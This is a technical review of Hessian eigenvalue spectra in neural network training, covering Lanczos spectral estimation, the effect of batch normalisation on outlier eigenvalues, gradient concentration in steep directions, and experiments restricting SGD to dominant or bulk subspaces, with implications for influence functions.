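The example spectrum has two distinct curvatures, so the method recovers it in two steps. It returns the values 10 and 0.01 with weights of about 0.01 and 0.99, because a random $v$ has about 1 per cent of its squared length in the ten steep directions. The first weight depends on only ten random components and is typically off by some 45 per cent in a single draw, so it helps to average over several draws.

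Ghorbani and colleagues checked the method on a network with 15,910 parameters, small enough for an exact calculation. The network had one hidden layer of 20 units and was trained on 1,000 MNIST digits. With 90 steps and 10 random vectors, the area between the estimated and exact density curves was about 0.0012, compared with an area of 1 under each curve. Another method, which fixes its polynomials in advance, blurred almost all the detail with the same amount of computation.

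For a CIFAR-10 network, 90 steps took about an hour on 10 GPUs. ResNet-18 on ImageNet took about 20 hours, and Inception V3, an image classifier with 27 million parameters, took about three days. The Hessian-vector products take nearly all of that time, and each one needs a pass over the entire training set.

The method is least informative about the flattest directions. The bell curves had a standard deviation of about 0.003, so the plotted density can't separate a curvature of 0.001 from one of 0.0001, although an undamped influence score weights the flatter direction ten times more heavily. Running more steps helps, and *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (Meterez, Nair and colleagues, 2026) gives the rule of thumb that $m$ steps resolve eigenvalues down to about $1/m^2$ of the largest. By that rule, 90 steps reach down to 1/8,100. Meterez and colleagues ran 1,200 steps on a language model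 with 150 million parameters, which reaches below a millionth, but the basis vectors filled 750 gigabytes of memory across 16 GPUs. Granziol and Juarev were limited to 10 steps on a model with 120 billion parameters, enough to reach about a hundredth of the largest eigenvalue.

With this tool, Ghorbani and colleagues tracked whole spectra through training. Large negative eigenvalues dominated at initialisation but vanished within the first 1 per cent of steps. After that, more than 99.99 per cent of the eigenvalues stayed close to zero. But when ResNet-18 finished training on ImageNet, its negative eigenvalues added up to almost as much as the positive ones in absolute value (0.434 against 0.449). Sagun and colleagues had found only tiny negative eigenvalues after training, and Ghorbani and colleagues suspect this was because the datasets were small enough for a network to fit perfectly.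 An influence method that inverts the true Hessian of a large model can't assume that the negative eigenvalues are negligible.

### With and without batch normalisation

The main comparison used a ResNet-32, an image classifier with 460,000 parameters, trained on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128. Ghorbani and colleagues removed batch normalisation from this network and from a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. They ran the same comparison on VGG-11, an older convolutional network with over 10 million parameters.

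Raw curvatures are misleading here because doubling the weights of a normalised layer leaves its output unchanged but divides the curvature along those weights by four. The study therefore compared the ratio $\lambda_1/\lambda_K$, the largest eigenvalue over the $K$-th largest, where $K$ is the number of classes. Rescaling all the weights doesn't affect this ratio. In ResNet-32, the ratio was consistently much higher without normalisation, and the largest eigenvalues were much farther from the rest. The same was true of the other two networks.

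In the ResNet-32 without normalisation, almost all of the squared length of the full training-set gradient lay in the span of the top 10 Hessian eigenvectors, as in the $f_{\text{top}}$ measurements of Gur-Ari and colleagues. The share was substantially lower in the normalised network.

So far this concerns the mean gradient. Ghorbani and colleagues also measured how mini-batch gradients are distributed, using the matrix

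$$\Sigma = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla L_i\,\nabla L_i^\top,$$

where $L_i$ is the loss on the $i$-th of $N$ mini-batches. After 9,000 steps without normalisation, almost 99 per cent of the total of $\Sigma$'s eigenvalues belonged to a few directions. These were nearly the same directions as the Hessian's outliers: throughout training, 99 per cent of the squared length of the outlier Hessian eigenvectors lay in the outlier subspace of $\Sigma$.

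This is closer to what influence functions use. Averaging over a random batch of 128 divides the covariance of the per-example gradients by 128 in every direction, which leaves the proportions between directions unchanged. The 99 per cent would therefore hold for per-example gradients too if $\Sigma$ contained only that covariance, but $\Sigma$ also includes the mean gradient, which averaging doesn't shrink. Relative to the covariance, the mean counts 128 times more in $\Sigma$ than it would for single examples, and some of the concentration may come from it. Examples with large gradients also contribute most to $\Sigma$, so the smaller gradients of well-fitted examples could be much less aligned with the steepest directions.

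Liao and Kyrillidis (2026), in *Understanding the Subspace Stabilization of the Hessian and Gradient Covariance Matrix*, removed the first difficulty by subtracting the mean. In two small networks without batch normalisation, one trained on MNIST and one on CIFAR-10, the top nine eigenvectors of the per-example gradient covariance spanned almost exactly the same subspace as the top nine of the Hessian. The differences between each class's average gradient and the overall average also spanned that subspace. These results show where the largest shared variation among per-example gradients lies, but not what fraction of a typical gradient lies there.

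The study's third network had batch normalisation, and the gap between outliers and bulk disappeared from both matrices. The overlap between the class averages and the Hessian's top subspace was only about 0.6. That subspace also turned quickly relative to the distance the parameters moved, even though its overlap from one step to the next stayed near 1. This network had three layers and the other CIFAR-10 network had two, so normalisation was not the only difference between them.

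Batch normalisation raises a further problem for influence estimates. During training, it makes an example's output, and therefore its loss, depend on the other examples in the batch. Ghorbani and colleagues defined the loss per batch for this reason.

### How far the ablation can be trusted

Removing batch normalisation changes accuracy as well as the spectrum. Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2019), in *PyHessian*, ran a similar ablation on CIFAR-10 and tuned the learning rate separately for each network. Without normalisation, the accuracy of a 20-layer ResNet fell from 92 to 87 per cent, that of a 32-layer one from 92 to 67 per cent, and that of a 38-layer one to 54 per cent. The 56-layer version failed to train. When networks with and without normalisation fit the data so differently, some of the difference between their Hessians may come from how well they have learned.

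Batch normalisation also doesn't always flatten the loss. In the 32-layer network, Yao and colleagues found that the sum of the eigenvalues rose to about 10,000 without normalisation, compared with 2,000 with it. But in the 20-layer network, the largest eigenvalue was lower without normalisation, at about 100 compared with 150. This is consistent with the 2019 ablation, which compared ratios between eigenvalues rather than their size. The two groups disagreed, however, about residual connections, the shortcuts that carry a layer's input past it. Ghorbani and colleagues found that removing them from ResNet-32 shrank the eigenvalues, whereas Yao and colleagues found a slight increase.

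The main effect is still plausible. Papyan traced the outliers to class averages, which are large partly because a layer's inputs have a sizeable average over the whole dataset. Batch normalization subtracts that average, which removes much of what made the outliers large. Suppose a layer has 100 independent inputs, each with mean 1 and variance 1. The average squared input is $100 + 1 = 101$ along the direction of the mean and 1 along any perpendicular direction. Subtracting the means makes it 1 in every direction.

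Real inputs are correlated, so some large directions remain after centring. *Dissecting Hessian* found that batch normalisation weakened the outliers and the overlap between top subspaces in the networks it studied, but did not eliminate either. Papyan also stresses that the outliers shrink towards the bulk without disappearing.

Other kinds of normalisation may not have the same effect. *Is Batch Norm unique?* (2020) compared several in a 26-layer image classifier after 50 training steps and found that most suppressed the outliers, but layer normalisation did not. Layer normalisation standardises the units within a single example instead of one unit across a batch. It is common in language models, so a result about batch-normalised image classifiers is a poor guide to language models.

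### Concentration in a noisy quadratic

The ablation links concentration to outliers but gives no reason why the gradient should stay along them, when in the valley it soon turned towards the flat axis. Theorem E.1 of Ghorbani and colleagues supplies a reason by adding noise. The true loss is

$$L(\theta)=\tfrac12(\theta-\theta^*)^\top H(\theta-\theta^*),$$

with its minimum at $\theta^*$. Each SGD step uses a noisy version in which a random vector $z$ shifts the minimum:

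$$\hat L(\theta)=\tfrac12(\theta-\theta^*+z)^\top H(\theta-\theta^*+z).$$

The shift has mean zero and covariance $S$, and each step draws a new one. In effect, every mini-batch has the same curvature but its own best parameters. The learning rate is $\eta = c/\lambda_1$ for some constant $c<1$. Then, as the number of steps $t$ grows, the expected squared update along the eigenvector $q_i$ tends to

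$$\mathbb{E}\left[\langle q_i,\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\rangle^2\right]\to \alpha\left(\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_1}\right)^2 q_i^\top S q_i .$$

The last factor is the variance of the shift along $q_i$, and $\alpha$ is roughly constant.

For the proof, follow a single eigenvector. Let $x_t$ be the displacement from the minimum along $q_i$, $\xi_t$ the random shift along it with variance $s$, and $a=\eta\lambda_i$. One step gives

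$$x_{t+1} = (1-a)\,x_t - a\,\xi_t .$$

The starting displacement shrinks by the factor $1-a$ at every step and dies out. The noise keeps adding new displacement until the two effects balance. At that point the variance $V$ of $x_t$ satisfies $V=(1-a)^2V+a^2s$, so $V = as/(2-a)$. The update is $-a(x_t+\xi_t)$, and its variance is

$$a^2(V+s) = \frac{2a^2 s}{2-a}.$$

Substituting $a = c\lambda_i/\lambda_1$ gives the theorem. The paper derives the same expression by writing out all $t$ steps and summing a geometric series. The factor $\alpha = 2c^2/(2-a)$ varies across directions, but only between $c^2$ and $2c^2$.

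If the shift is equally large in every direction, a direction with 1/100 of the top curvature receives about 1/10,000 as much of the squared update as the steepest direction. In the example spectrum the curvature ratio is 1/1,000, so each flat direction receives about a millionth as much as a steep one, and the 990 flat directions together receive about 0.01 per cent of the total.

According to the 2019 study, there is no reason to expect the gradient to align with the outlier eigenvectors without noise, because all that remains is the displacement from the starting point, which shrinks during training. *DOME* (2025) describes later experiments in which this alignment emerged when mini-batches were small relative to the dataset.

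The paper's second condition concerns the shape of the noise. If $S$ is similar to the Hessian, steep directions receive larger shifts and the alignment strengthens. A direction with 1/100 the curvature of a steeper one then receives about a millionth of its squared update. If $S$ is similar to the inverse Hessian, the alignment weakens, and the same direction receives about 1/100.

The gradient noise in this model is $Hz$, whose covariance is $HSH$. Inverse-Hessian noise, $S=H^{-1}$, makes that covariance equal to $H$, which is a standard approximation and the idealised relation behind the example spectrum. Equal shifts in all directions make it equal to $H^2$. Much of the concentration in the theorem therefore comes from the assumption that noise moves the minimum and reaches the gradient only after multiplication by $H$. If the gradient noise were equally strong in every direction, the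 squared updates would differ by less than a factor of two.

The theorem describes the noisy SGD update, whereas the ResNet-32 measurement concerned the gradient over the full training set. The same recursion also gives the full gradient, which is $\lambda_i x_t$ along $q_i$. Its variance is $\lambda_i^2V$, which grows roughly as $\lambda_i^3$ when the shifts are equal. The full gradient should be even more concentrated than the updates, because noise pushes the parameters further from the minimum along steep directions than along flat ones.

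Real training may be too short to reach the theorem's limit. With $c=0.5$, a direction with a millionth of the top curvature needs about two million steps for its starting displacement to shrink to 37 per cent of its initial size. The ResNet-32 trained for about 100,000 steps. In such directions the gradient mostly reflects the parameters' remaining distance from the minimum.

A fixed quadratic also describes a network only locally. Meterez and colleagues tested a closely related approximation, built from the Gauss–Newton matrix, by training their language model on it instead of the true loss. When they started 90 per cent of the way through training, the approximation predicted the decrease in loss to within 10 per cent for at least another 8 per cent of the training budget. When they started in the first half, it usually failed within 1 or 2 per cent of the budget. The theorem's setting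 is therefore more realistic late in training than early, when concentration first appears.

### Why the authors saw concentration as harmful

Ghorbani and colleagues concluded that the flat directions matter even though gradients concentrate in the steep ones. Large outlier eigenvalues force a low learning rate, and at that rate the flat directions converge slowly. In the example spectrum, a learning rate of $1/\lambda_1 = 0.1$ removes a steep displacement in one step but only 0.1 per cent of a flat one, so halving the flat displacement takes about 690 steps.

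This would be harmless if the flat directions contributed little to the loss. The study tested this by measuring the $L_1$ energy of the spectrum, which is the sum of the eigenvalues' absolute values. In a converged ResNet-32 without batch normalisation, eigenvalues in a small ball around zero accounted for almost 50 per cent of this energy. If the parameters were equally far from the minimum in every direction, those near-flat directions would cause almost half of the excess loss. In the example spectrum, the corresponding share is only $9.9/109.9$, or 9 per cent.

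The study also compared the gradient with the straight path from the current parameters to the final ones. Without batch normalization the two were almost orthogonal throughout training, and with it they were significantly better aligned. Near-orthogonality on its own is weak evidence, since two random directions in 460,000 dimensions have a typical cosine of about 0.0015. Even in the noiseless example spectrum, with a displacement of 1 along every eigenvector, the cosine between the gradient and the path is only 0.11. The difference between the two networks is stronger evidence, although the final parameters are only a proxy for the true minimum.

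Earlier work had found that training with batch normalisation becomes slow and unstable when the means and standard deviations come from the whole dataset instead of the mini-batch. If batch normalisation speeds up training by suppressing outlier eigenvalues, the outliers should persist in that case. Ghorbani and colleagues tested this by training a ResNet-32 each way. Strong outliers did appear with full-dataset statistics, but the largest eigenvalue was roughly the same in both networks, so it couldn't explain the difference in speed alone.

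This is a closer comparison than the ablation, because both networks contain normalisation layers. But the full-dataset version also used a learning rate 100 times smaller, which would slow training regardless of the spectrum. The paper reports this difference only in an appendix. Ghorbani and colleagues still called the explanation a conjecture when they presented the work in June 2019.

Measurements on a language model support the more general point that flat directions hold much of the remaining loss. On a quadratic, the loss above the minimum is

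$$\sum_i \frac{(g\cdot v_i)^2}{2\lambda_i},$$

where $g$ is the mean gradient. This is half of what the self-influence formula would give if $g$ were an example's gradient. Meterez and colleagues estimated the terms of this sum at the end of training, after rescaling the parameters as Adam does. Using the Gauss–Newton matrix, they found that the curvature in the tail of the spectrum falls roughly in inverse proportion to an eigenvector's rank. Over a hundredfold increase in rank, their fitted exponents imply that the squared gradient component falls by a factor of 130 to 210, but the loss attributable to each direction falls only to between 40 and 63 per cent of its former value.

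The model behind Theorem E.1 allows a similar calculation for influence, which the 2019 paper does not discuss. Treat each training example as a mini-batch of one. At the minimum its gradient is $g=Hz$, so its undamped self-influence is

$$g^\top H^{-1}g = z^\top H z = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(z\cdot q_i)^2 .$$

If the shifts are equal in all directions, the squared gradient is proportional to $\lambda_i^2$ and the self-influence to $\lambda_i$. In the example spectrum, the flat directions would then hold 0.01 per cent of the squared gradient and 9 per cent of the self-influence. Under the earlier idealisation, the squared gradient is proportional to $\lambda_i$, and the flat directions hold 9 per cent of it and 99 per cent of the self-influence. The share of influence in the flat directions can therefore vary widely even when alignment is high.

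If an example shifted the minimum equally in every direction, each direction's share of the self-influence would match its share of the $L_1$ energy. For the unnormalised ResNet-32, almost half of the self-influence would then come from directions with eigenvalues near zero. This is only a rough estimate, because the $L_1$ energy counts negative eigenvalues as positive and real examples may not shift the minimum equally in every direction.

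## What happens when training is confined to the dominant subspace

In *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, Song, Ahn and Yun (2024) tested whether learning happens in a tiny subspace by discarding part of every update. Their networks stopped improving when only the dominant part of each update was kept, but trained about as well as usual when that part was removed.

### Two modified versions of SGD

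Let $g_t$ be the mini-batch gradient at step $t$, $\eta$ the learning rate and $P$ the projection onto the top $k$ Hessian eigenvectors at the current parameters, so that $Pg_t=\sum_{i\le k}(g_t\cdot v_i)\,v_i$. The two modified algorithms are

$$\text{Dom-SGD:}\quad \theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,Pg_t,$$

$$\text{Bulk-SGD:}\quad \theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,(I-P)\,g_t .$$

The two updates add up to the ordinary SGD update, and neither algorithm enlarges the part it keeps. Song and colleagues recomputed the eigenvectors at every step, so Dom-SGD could follow the subspace as it turned. They used three small networks:

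| Network | Training data | $k$ | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 3 layers of width 200 | 5,000 MNIST digits | 10 | 0.01 |
| Convolutional, 3 layers of width 32 | 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs | 10 | 0.001 |
| Transformer, 2 layers | 1,000 sentences from SST2, labelled positive or negative | 2 | 0.001 |

The Transformer is the architecture behind current language models. All three networks trained for 20,000 steps in total, using batches of 50 and a squared-error loss.

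Each run began with ordinary SGD and switched algorithms when a moving average of $\lVert Pg\rVert/\lVert g\rVert$ passed 0.95, where $g$ is the gradient over the whole training set. Alignment is the square of this ratio, so the threshold corresponds to an alignment of $0.95^2$, or about 0.90. At the switch, the convolutional network classified 53 per cent of its training examples correctly and the Transformer 69 per cent, so both still had plenty of room to improve.

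By the first-order argument of Gur-Ari and colleagues, Dom-SGD should then achieve about 90 per cent of the usual decrease in the loss, and Bulk-SGD about 10 per cent. Curvature alone doesn't invalidate this prediction. A step along one component of the mean gradient raises a quadratic loss only if the curvature in that direction exceeds $2/\eta$, which is 200 for the digit network, and the curvatures in these runs stayed below this.

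The results were nearly the opposite of the prediction. In all three networks the loss stopped falling after the switch to Dom-SGD, and over a long run it rose slowly. Under Bulk-SGD it fell about as fast as under ordinary SGD, judging by eye from the paper's plots, since the losses aren't tabulated. The distance the parameters travelled after the switch levelled off early under Dom-SGD but kept growing under Bulk-SGD, much as it did under SGD. A preliminary run on the full MNIST dataset showed the same pattern in test accuracy.

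Song and colleagues call the gradient's alignment with the dominant subspace "spurious". In their explanation, mini-batch noise keeps pushing the parameters up the steep walls of a valley in the loss, and the dominant part of the gradient mostly points back down to the valley floor. *Suspicious Alignment of SGD* proves that on a quadratic loss with a large enough gap between steep and flat curvatures, there are step sizes at which updates confined to the dominant subspace raise the expected loss, while updates confined to the remaining "bulk" directions lower it.

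### Gradient length and remaining loss

The share of a gradient that lies in a subspace is a poor measure of how much the loss can still fall there. On a quadratic, each direction $v_i$ with curvature $\lambda_i$ contributes $(g\cdot v_i)^2/2\lambda_i$ to the remaining loss. For a gradient of length 1 with an alignment of 0.90, and the example spectrum's curvatures of 10 in the dominant subspace and 0.01 in the bulk, the dominant subspace accounts for $0.90/20 = 0.045$ of the remaining loss and the bulk for $0.10/0.02 = 5$.

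The dominant subspace therefore contains 90 per cent of the squared gradient but less than 1 per cent of the loss that training could still remove. The two subspaces would have equal shares of that loss only if the alignment reached 0.999. Gur-Ari and colleagues proposed a reduced Newton step that inverts the Hessian inside the dominant subspace, but even this step would remove only the 0.045 of loss in that subspace and leave the 5 outside it.

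Influence scores also divide by curvature, so by the same arithmetic, a subspace that contains most of the gradient may not contain most of the influence. Neither this arithmetic nor Song and colleagues' experiments show how much influence is lost in practice by truncating to that subspace. The experiments projected mini-batch gradients during training, whereas an influence score combines the gradients of two individual examples after training.

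### Other losses, learning rates and optimisers

Song and colleagues repeated the test in many other settings, though they report the bulk-only half in only some of them.

| Training method | Loss with dominant part only | Loss with bulk part only |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, the three networks above | stops falling | falls about as fast as with SGD |
| SGD with cross-entropy loss, same networks | stops falling | not reported |
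| SGD, VGG-11 and ResNet-8 on CIFAR-10 photographs | stops falling | not reported |
| Full-batch gradient descent, high learning rate | stops falling | keeps falling (digit network) |
| SGD, high learning rate | rises | not reported |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation, digit network | stops falling | keeps falling |
| SGD with momentum, digit network | stops falling | not reported |
| Adam, digit network | stops falling | not reported |

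Alignment also occurred without mini-batch noise in the runs with a high learning rate. When full-batch gradient descent trained the digit network with a learning rate of $\eta = 0.1$, the largest curvature rose to about $2/\eta = 20$ and stayed near that value, a regime known as the *edge of stability*. The gradient's alignment rose sharply at the same point. When Song and colleagues switched algorithms at step 2,500, the dominant part of the update alone again made no progress, while the bulk part alone did about as well as the full update.

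Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is a training method designed to find flat minima. Each step moves a short distance uphill on the loss, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the original parameters. SAM's updates also came to lie almost entirely in the dominant subspace, and removing the part in that subspace did not harm training here either.

The tests with momentum and Adam are weaker evidence. With momentum, between 25 and 64 per cent of an update's squared length lay in the dominant subspace. With Adam, the share was at most about 25 per cent. Restricting Adam to that subspace therefore discards most of every update, so its failure is unsurprising.

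These optimisers are more informative about what speeds training up. Song and colleagues defined an *effective learning rate* for each subspace. For the bulk it is

$$\eta^{\text{bulk}}_t=\frac{(\theta_t-\theta_{t+1})\cdot(I-P)g}{\lVert (I-P)g\rVert^2},$$

and the dominant version has $P$ in place of $I-P$. Plain gradient descent has the same rate in both. For the digit network, trained with full batches and a nominal rate of 0.01, adding momentum changed the mean dominant rate to 0.0012 and the bulk rate to 0.1005.

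We would expect a steady gradient to produce the tenfold increase in the bulk, because momentum with a factor of 0.9 adds up past gradients with weights $1, 0.9, 0.81$ and so on, which sum to 10. When the gradient keeps changing sign, as it does when the parameters bounce between steep walls of the loss, the terms partly cancel.

Adam with momentum showed the largest gap between the dominant and bulk rates. On the Transformer, with a nominal rate of 0.001, its mean dominant rate was 0.0004 and its bulk rate was 2.66. Across the methods and networks tested, a higher bulk rate correlated with faster training. But the optimisers also differ in other ways, so this correlation can't isolate the effect of the bulk updates.

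### Scaling the two parts separately

An experiment that changes one part and leaves the other alone does isolate it. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BSFA*, replaced the SGD update with

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\left(\alpha P+\gamma(I-P)\right)g_t ,$$

where $\alpha$ scales the dominant part and $\gamma$ the bulk part. Dom-SGD is the case $\alpha=1,\gamma=0$, and Bulk-SGD the case $\alpha=0,\gamma=1$.

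They trained a two-layer Transformer with 2 million parameters on SST2, with $k=2$, and first confirmed that dominant-only updates failed and bulk-only updates worked. Then, from step 4,000 of ordinary training, they set one factor at a time to 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2 or 3. Changing $\alpha$ had little effect on how fast the loss fell, but larger values made loss spikes higher and more frequent. Changing $\gamma$ strongly affected the speed, and $\gamma=3$ trained much faster than the tuned SGD baseline.

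Tripling both factors, which is the same as tripling the learning rate, made training diverge, but tripling either one alone did not. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the dominant part governs stability and the bulk part governs speed, though these results imply that stability also depends on how fast the parameters move through the bulk.

BSFA turns the finding into a training method of the same name, which damps the dominant part and amplifies the bulk. With $\alpha=0.5$ and $\gamma=4$, two image classifiers (ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-100) needed 50 passes through the data to match the test accuracy that SGD with momentum reached in 200.

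The Lanczos method is too slow for larger models, so Zhou and colleagues estimated the steep directions block by block, using principal component analysis of recent updates. They reasoned that updates vary most along the directions in which the parameters oscillate. With this method, a language model with 72 million parameters reached a validation loss of 2.49 in 50,000 steps and 5.9 hours, compared with 2.54 in 100,000 steps and 10.7 hours for AdamW, a standard variant of Adam. The method used 18.2 gigabytes of memory per processor, compared with 10.2 for AdamW.

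The language-model result is less direct evidence about the Hessian because the method halved the updates along 50 estimated directions per block, left the input and output layers alone, and used values of $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ tuned for the task. The controlled sweep on the small Transformer used true Hessian eigenvectors, so it is more direct evidence about the roles of the two subspaces.

### Training in the bulk from the first step

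Song and colleagues switched to Bulk-SGD only after the gradient had aligned. Zakarin and Singh (2025), in *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions*, used it from the start. They trained a fully connected network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs for 200 passes, recomputed the eigenvectors every 10 steps, and varied the number of directions removed. With the Hessian computed on all 5,000 examples, the test accuracies in per cent were:

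| Learning rate | $k=1$ | $k=5$ | $k=10$ | $k=20$ | Ordinary SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 39.5 | 38.0 | 38.6 | 37.6 | 39.7 |
| 0.05 | 39.6 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 35.9 | 39.7 |
| 0.1 | 40.8 | 39.8 | 39.5 | 32.5 | 40.8 |

Bulk-only training, which removes the top $k$ Hessian directions, can match SGD, but not reliably. Removing ten directions lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point, but removing 20 at the highest learning rate lowered it by eight. Results varied more when the Hessian was computed from 200 or 500 examples, and accuracy fell as low as 18 per cent for $k=20$. For a convolutional network trained at a learning rate of 0.01, accuracy fell from 54.8 to 34.6 per cent in one case with $k=5$, but stayed within about two points of SGD with $k=10$ or 20.

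The failures at higher learning rates seem to come from rising curvature. Under SGD the largest eigenvalues rose and then levelled off, but under Bulk-SGD they kept rising throughout training, and the length of the gradient grew too. Song and colleagues had also found that Bulk-SGD raised the largest curvature faster than SGD did, while Dom-SGD lowered it.

Zakarin and Singh found that curvature increased across the whole spectrum, so training can become unstable even with the steepest directions removed from the update. Once the curvature along a remaining direction exceeds $2/\eta$, each step along it overshoots the minimum by more than the last. This would explain why bulk-only training tolerates a higher learning rate at first and then breaks down, as it did when they raised the rate after 6,000 steps of SGD on MNIST digits.

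Updates in the dominant subspace are also somewhat useful very early in training. When Zakarin and Singh switched to Dom-SGD at step 30 on the digits, the loss kept falling until about step 50, faster than it did with Bulk-SGD. Bulk-SGD still ended with a lower training loss than SGD from most switching points, and the lowest losses came from switching within the first 30 steps.

Lower training loss didn't always mean better predictions on new data. Zakarin and Singh also scaled the dominant and bulk parts of the update separately, as Zhou and colleagues did, and found that updates weighted towards the bulk gave the lowest training loss on CIFAR-10. Updates with relatively more weight on the dominant part gave the highest test accuracies, although some bulk-heavy settings came close. This conflicts with the test accuracy gains that Zhou and colleagues report, though Zakarin and Singh used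 far less data. It is still unclear whether the dominant part helps generalisation, and the evidence that learning happens in the bulk comes mainly from training loss.

### Several workers

Large training runs spread the work over many processors, called workers. In *local SGD*, each worker takes several steps on its own data, then all workers replace their parameters with the average. In *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD*, Dimlioglu, Topollai and Choromanska (2026) repeated the projection test with four workers that averaged their parameters every five steps. They used the same kinds of network and data as Song and colleagues, with 5,000 training examples for each.

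Dimlioglu and colleagues projected the workers' average movement over each round. The workers moved freely between averages, so this test restricts training less than Dom-SGD does. Even so, the loss stalled or diverged when they kept only the dominant part of the average movement. When they kept only the bulk part, the loss closely followed that of ordinary local SGD and sometimes fell slightly faster. Removing ten directions from the movement of their digit network, which has 199,210 parameters, made almost no difference.

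They then scaled the two parts after tuning the learning rate for ordinary local SGD. To avoid computing the Hessian, they estimated the steep directions from the differences between workers, which are largest in those directions because of the combined effect of noise and curvature. Shrinking the bulk part slowed training substantially in all three networks, and enlarging it sped training up, though the losses were noisier at the largest factors.

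Unlike Zhou and colleagues, they also found that shrinking the dominant part sped up training and enlarging it slowed training. The estimated subspace may account for some of this difference. For the digit and photograph networks, it had up to 24 dimensions, more than the ten dominant eigenvectors, so it must have included some bulk directions.

### Two meanings of "bulk"

*Understanding Gradient Descent Through the Training Jacobian* (Belrose and Scherlis, 2024) reports that a network trained only in its "bulk" fails to learn. This appears to contradict the results above, but the paper defines the bulk differently, by how the whole training run affects a small change to the starting parameters.

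The *training Jacobian* is the matrix of derivatives of the final parameters with respect to the initial ones. Its singular values measure how much training stretches or shrinks a small change to the initial parameters in each direction. Belrose and Scherlis computed it for a network with 4,810 parameters that classified small images of digits. Training stretched changes in roughly 500 directions and shrank them in about 750. In about 3,000 directions, which they call the bulk, the singular value was almost exactly 1, so training left changes nearly unaltered.

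A quadratic loss shows the difference between the two definitions of the bulk. Under gradient descent with very small steps, a displacement along an eigenvector with curvature $\lambda$ shrinks by the factor $e^{-\lambda t}$ after time $t$. Suppose the two-parameter valley also has a third parameter $c$ that doesn't affect the loss. At $t=1000$ the factor is practically zero for the steep axis $a$, about 0.00005 for the flat axis $b$, and 1 for $c$. With $k=1$, the Hessian's bulk consists of $b$ and $c$, but the Jacobian's bulk contains only $c$. Training in the Hessian's bulk can therefore still reduce the loss by moving along $b$, while training in the Jacobian's bulk can't change the loss.

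In the digit network, changing the trained parameters along the Jacobian's bulk had almost no effect on predictions for test images, though it did affect predictions for random noise. These directions are nearly irrelevant to the data, so there is little to learn in them. Training restricted to a subspace of bulk directions succeeded only when Belrose and Scherlis enlarged it to around 4,000 dimensions, which added about 1,000 directions from outside the bulk. Training also succeeded when restricted to about 300 of the directions that training shrinks.

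The dimension counts also allow both results to be true. With ten classes, the Hessian's bulk has 4,800 dimensions in this network. About 1,810 dimensions lie outside the Jacobian's bulk, and at least 1,800 of those must lie in the Hessian's bulk. The learning that Song and colleagues found outside the dominant subspace can happen in this overlap.

The projection experiments also don't rule out training in another kind of small subspace. Song and colleagues cite earlier work in which a ResNet-8 learned CIFAR-10 in 15 dimensions with no loss of test accuracy. That subspace came from a principal component analysis of the parameters' path earlier in training. When a path runs along a valley floor, this analysis finds the flat direction.

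## How noise and step size push the gradient into steep directions

Song and colleagues attribute the failure of training only along the dominant directions to mini-batch noise, which repeatedly pushes the parameters up the steep walls of a valley in the loss. A short calculation on a quadratic loss shows how strongly noise affects the gradient's alignment with the steep directions.

### Training without noise

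Let $x_i$ be the parameters' displacement from the minimum along the eigenvector $v_i$, which has curvature $\lambda_i$. The mean gradient has the component $\lambda_i x_i$ in that direction, and a noise-free step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the displacement by $1-\eta\lambda_i$. After $t$ steps, the squared gradient component is

$$\lambda_i^2\,(1-\eta\lambda_i)^{2t}\,x_i(0)^2 .$$

In the example spectrum, with a learning rate of 0.05 and a starting displacement of 1 in every direction, the ten steep directions initially contribute $10\times10^2=1000$ to the gradient's squared length. The 990 flat ones contribute $990\times0.01^2=0.099$, so the alignment starts at 99.99 per cent.

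Each step halves the steep displacements but shrinks the flat ones by only 0.05 per cent. By the seventh step, most of the gradient's squared length lies in the flat directions. After 20 steps, the steep directions contribute $1000\times0.25^{20}\approx 9\times10^{-10}$ to the squared length and the flat ones contribute 0.097, so the alignment has fallen to about one part in 100 million.

### Training with noise

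SGD adds a random error $\xi$ to the gradient at every step. Suppose the errors are independent with mean zero, and that their covariance is $c$ times the Hessian, so that the variance along an eigenvector with curvature $\lambda$ is $c\lambda$. The displacement in that direction then follows

$$x_{t+1}=(1-\eta\lambda)\,x_t-\eta\,\xi_t .$$

This is the recursion behind Theorem E.1 of Ghorbani and colleagues, with the noise written as an error in the gradient instead of a shift of the minimum. As in that proof, the variance $V$ of the displacement settles where shrinkage and new noise balance. Here $V=(1-\eta\lambda)^2V+\eta^2c\lambda$, so $V=\eta c/(2-\eta\lambda)$. The expected squared component of the mean gradient is $\lambda^2V$, or

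$$\frac{\eta c\lambda^2}{2-\eta\lambda}.$$

In the example spectrum, each steep direction contributes $0.05\times100\,c/1.5\approx3.33c$ to the expected squared gradient, so all ten contribute $33.3c$. The 990 flat directions together contribute about $0.0025c$. The alignment is again 99.99 per cent, whatever the noise strength $c$. The limiting alignment is close to its starting value because this kind of noise makes the variance of the displacement nearly equal in every direction, at $0.033c$ in steep directions and $0.025c$ in flat ones.

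The noise strength affects the alignment before it reaches its limit. The table shows how the alignment changes from the same starting point, calculated from the expected squared gradient in each group of directions.

| Step | No noise | Weak noise, $c=0.0003$ | Stronger noise, $c=0.03$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.99% | 99.99% | 99.99% |
| 5 | 90.8% | 90.9% | 95.3% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 10.1% | 91.1% |
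| 20 | 0.000001% | 9.3% | 91.2% |
| 2,000 | 0% | 42.7% | 98.7% |
| 10,000 | 0% | 99.95% | 99.99% |

Even a small displacement in steep directions can push the gradient into them. With the stronger noise, the typical steep displacement at step 20 is only 0.03, compared with 0.99 in each flat direction.

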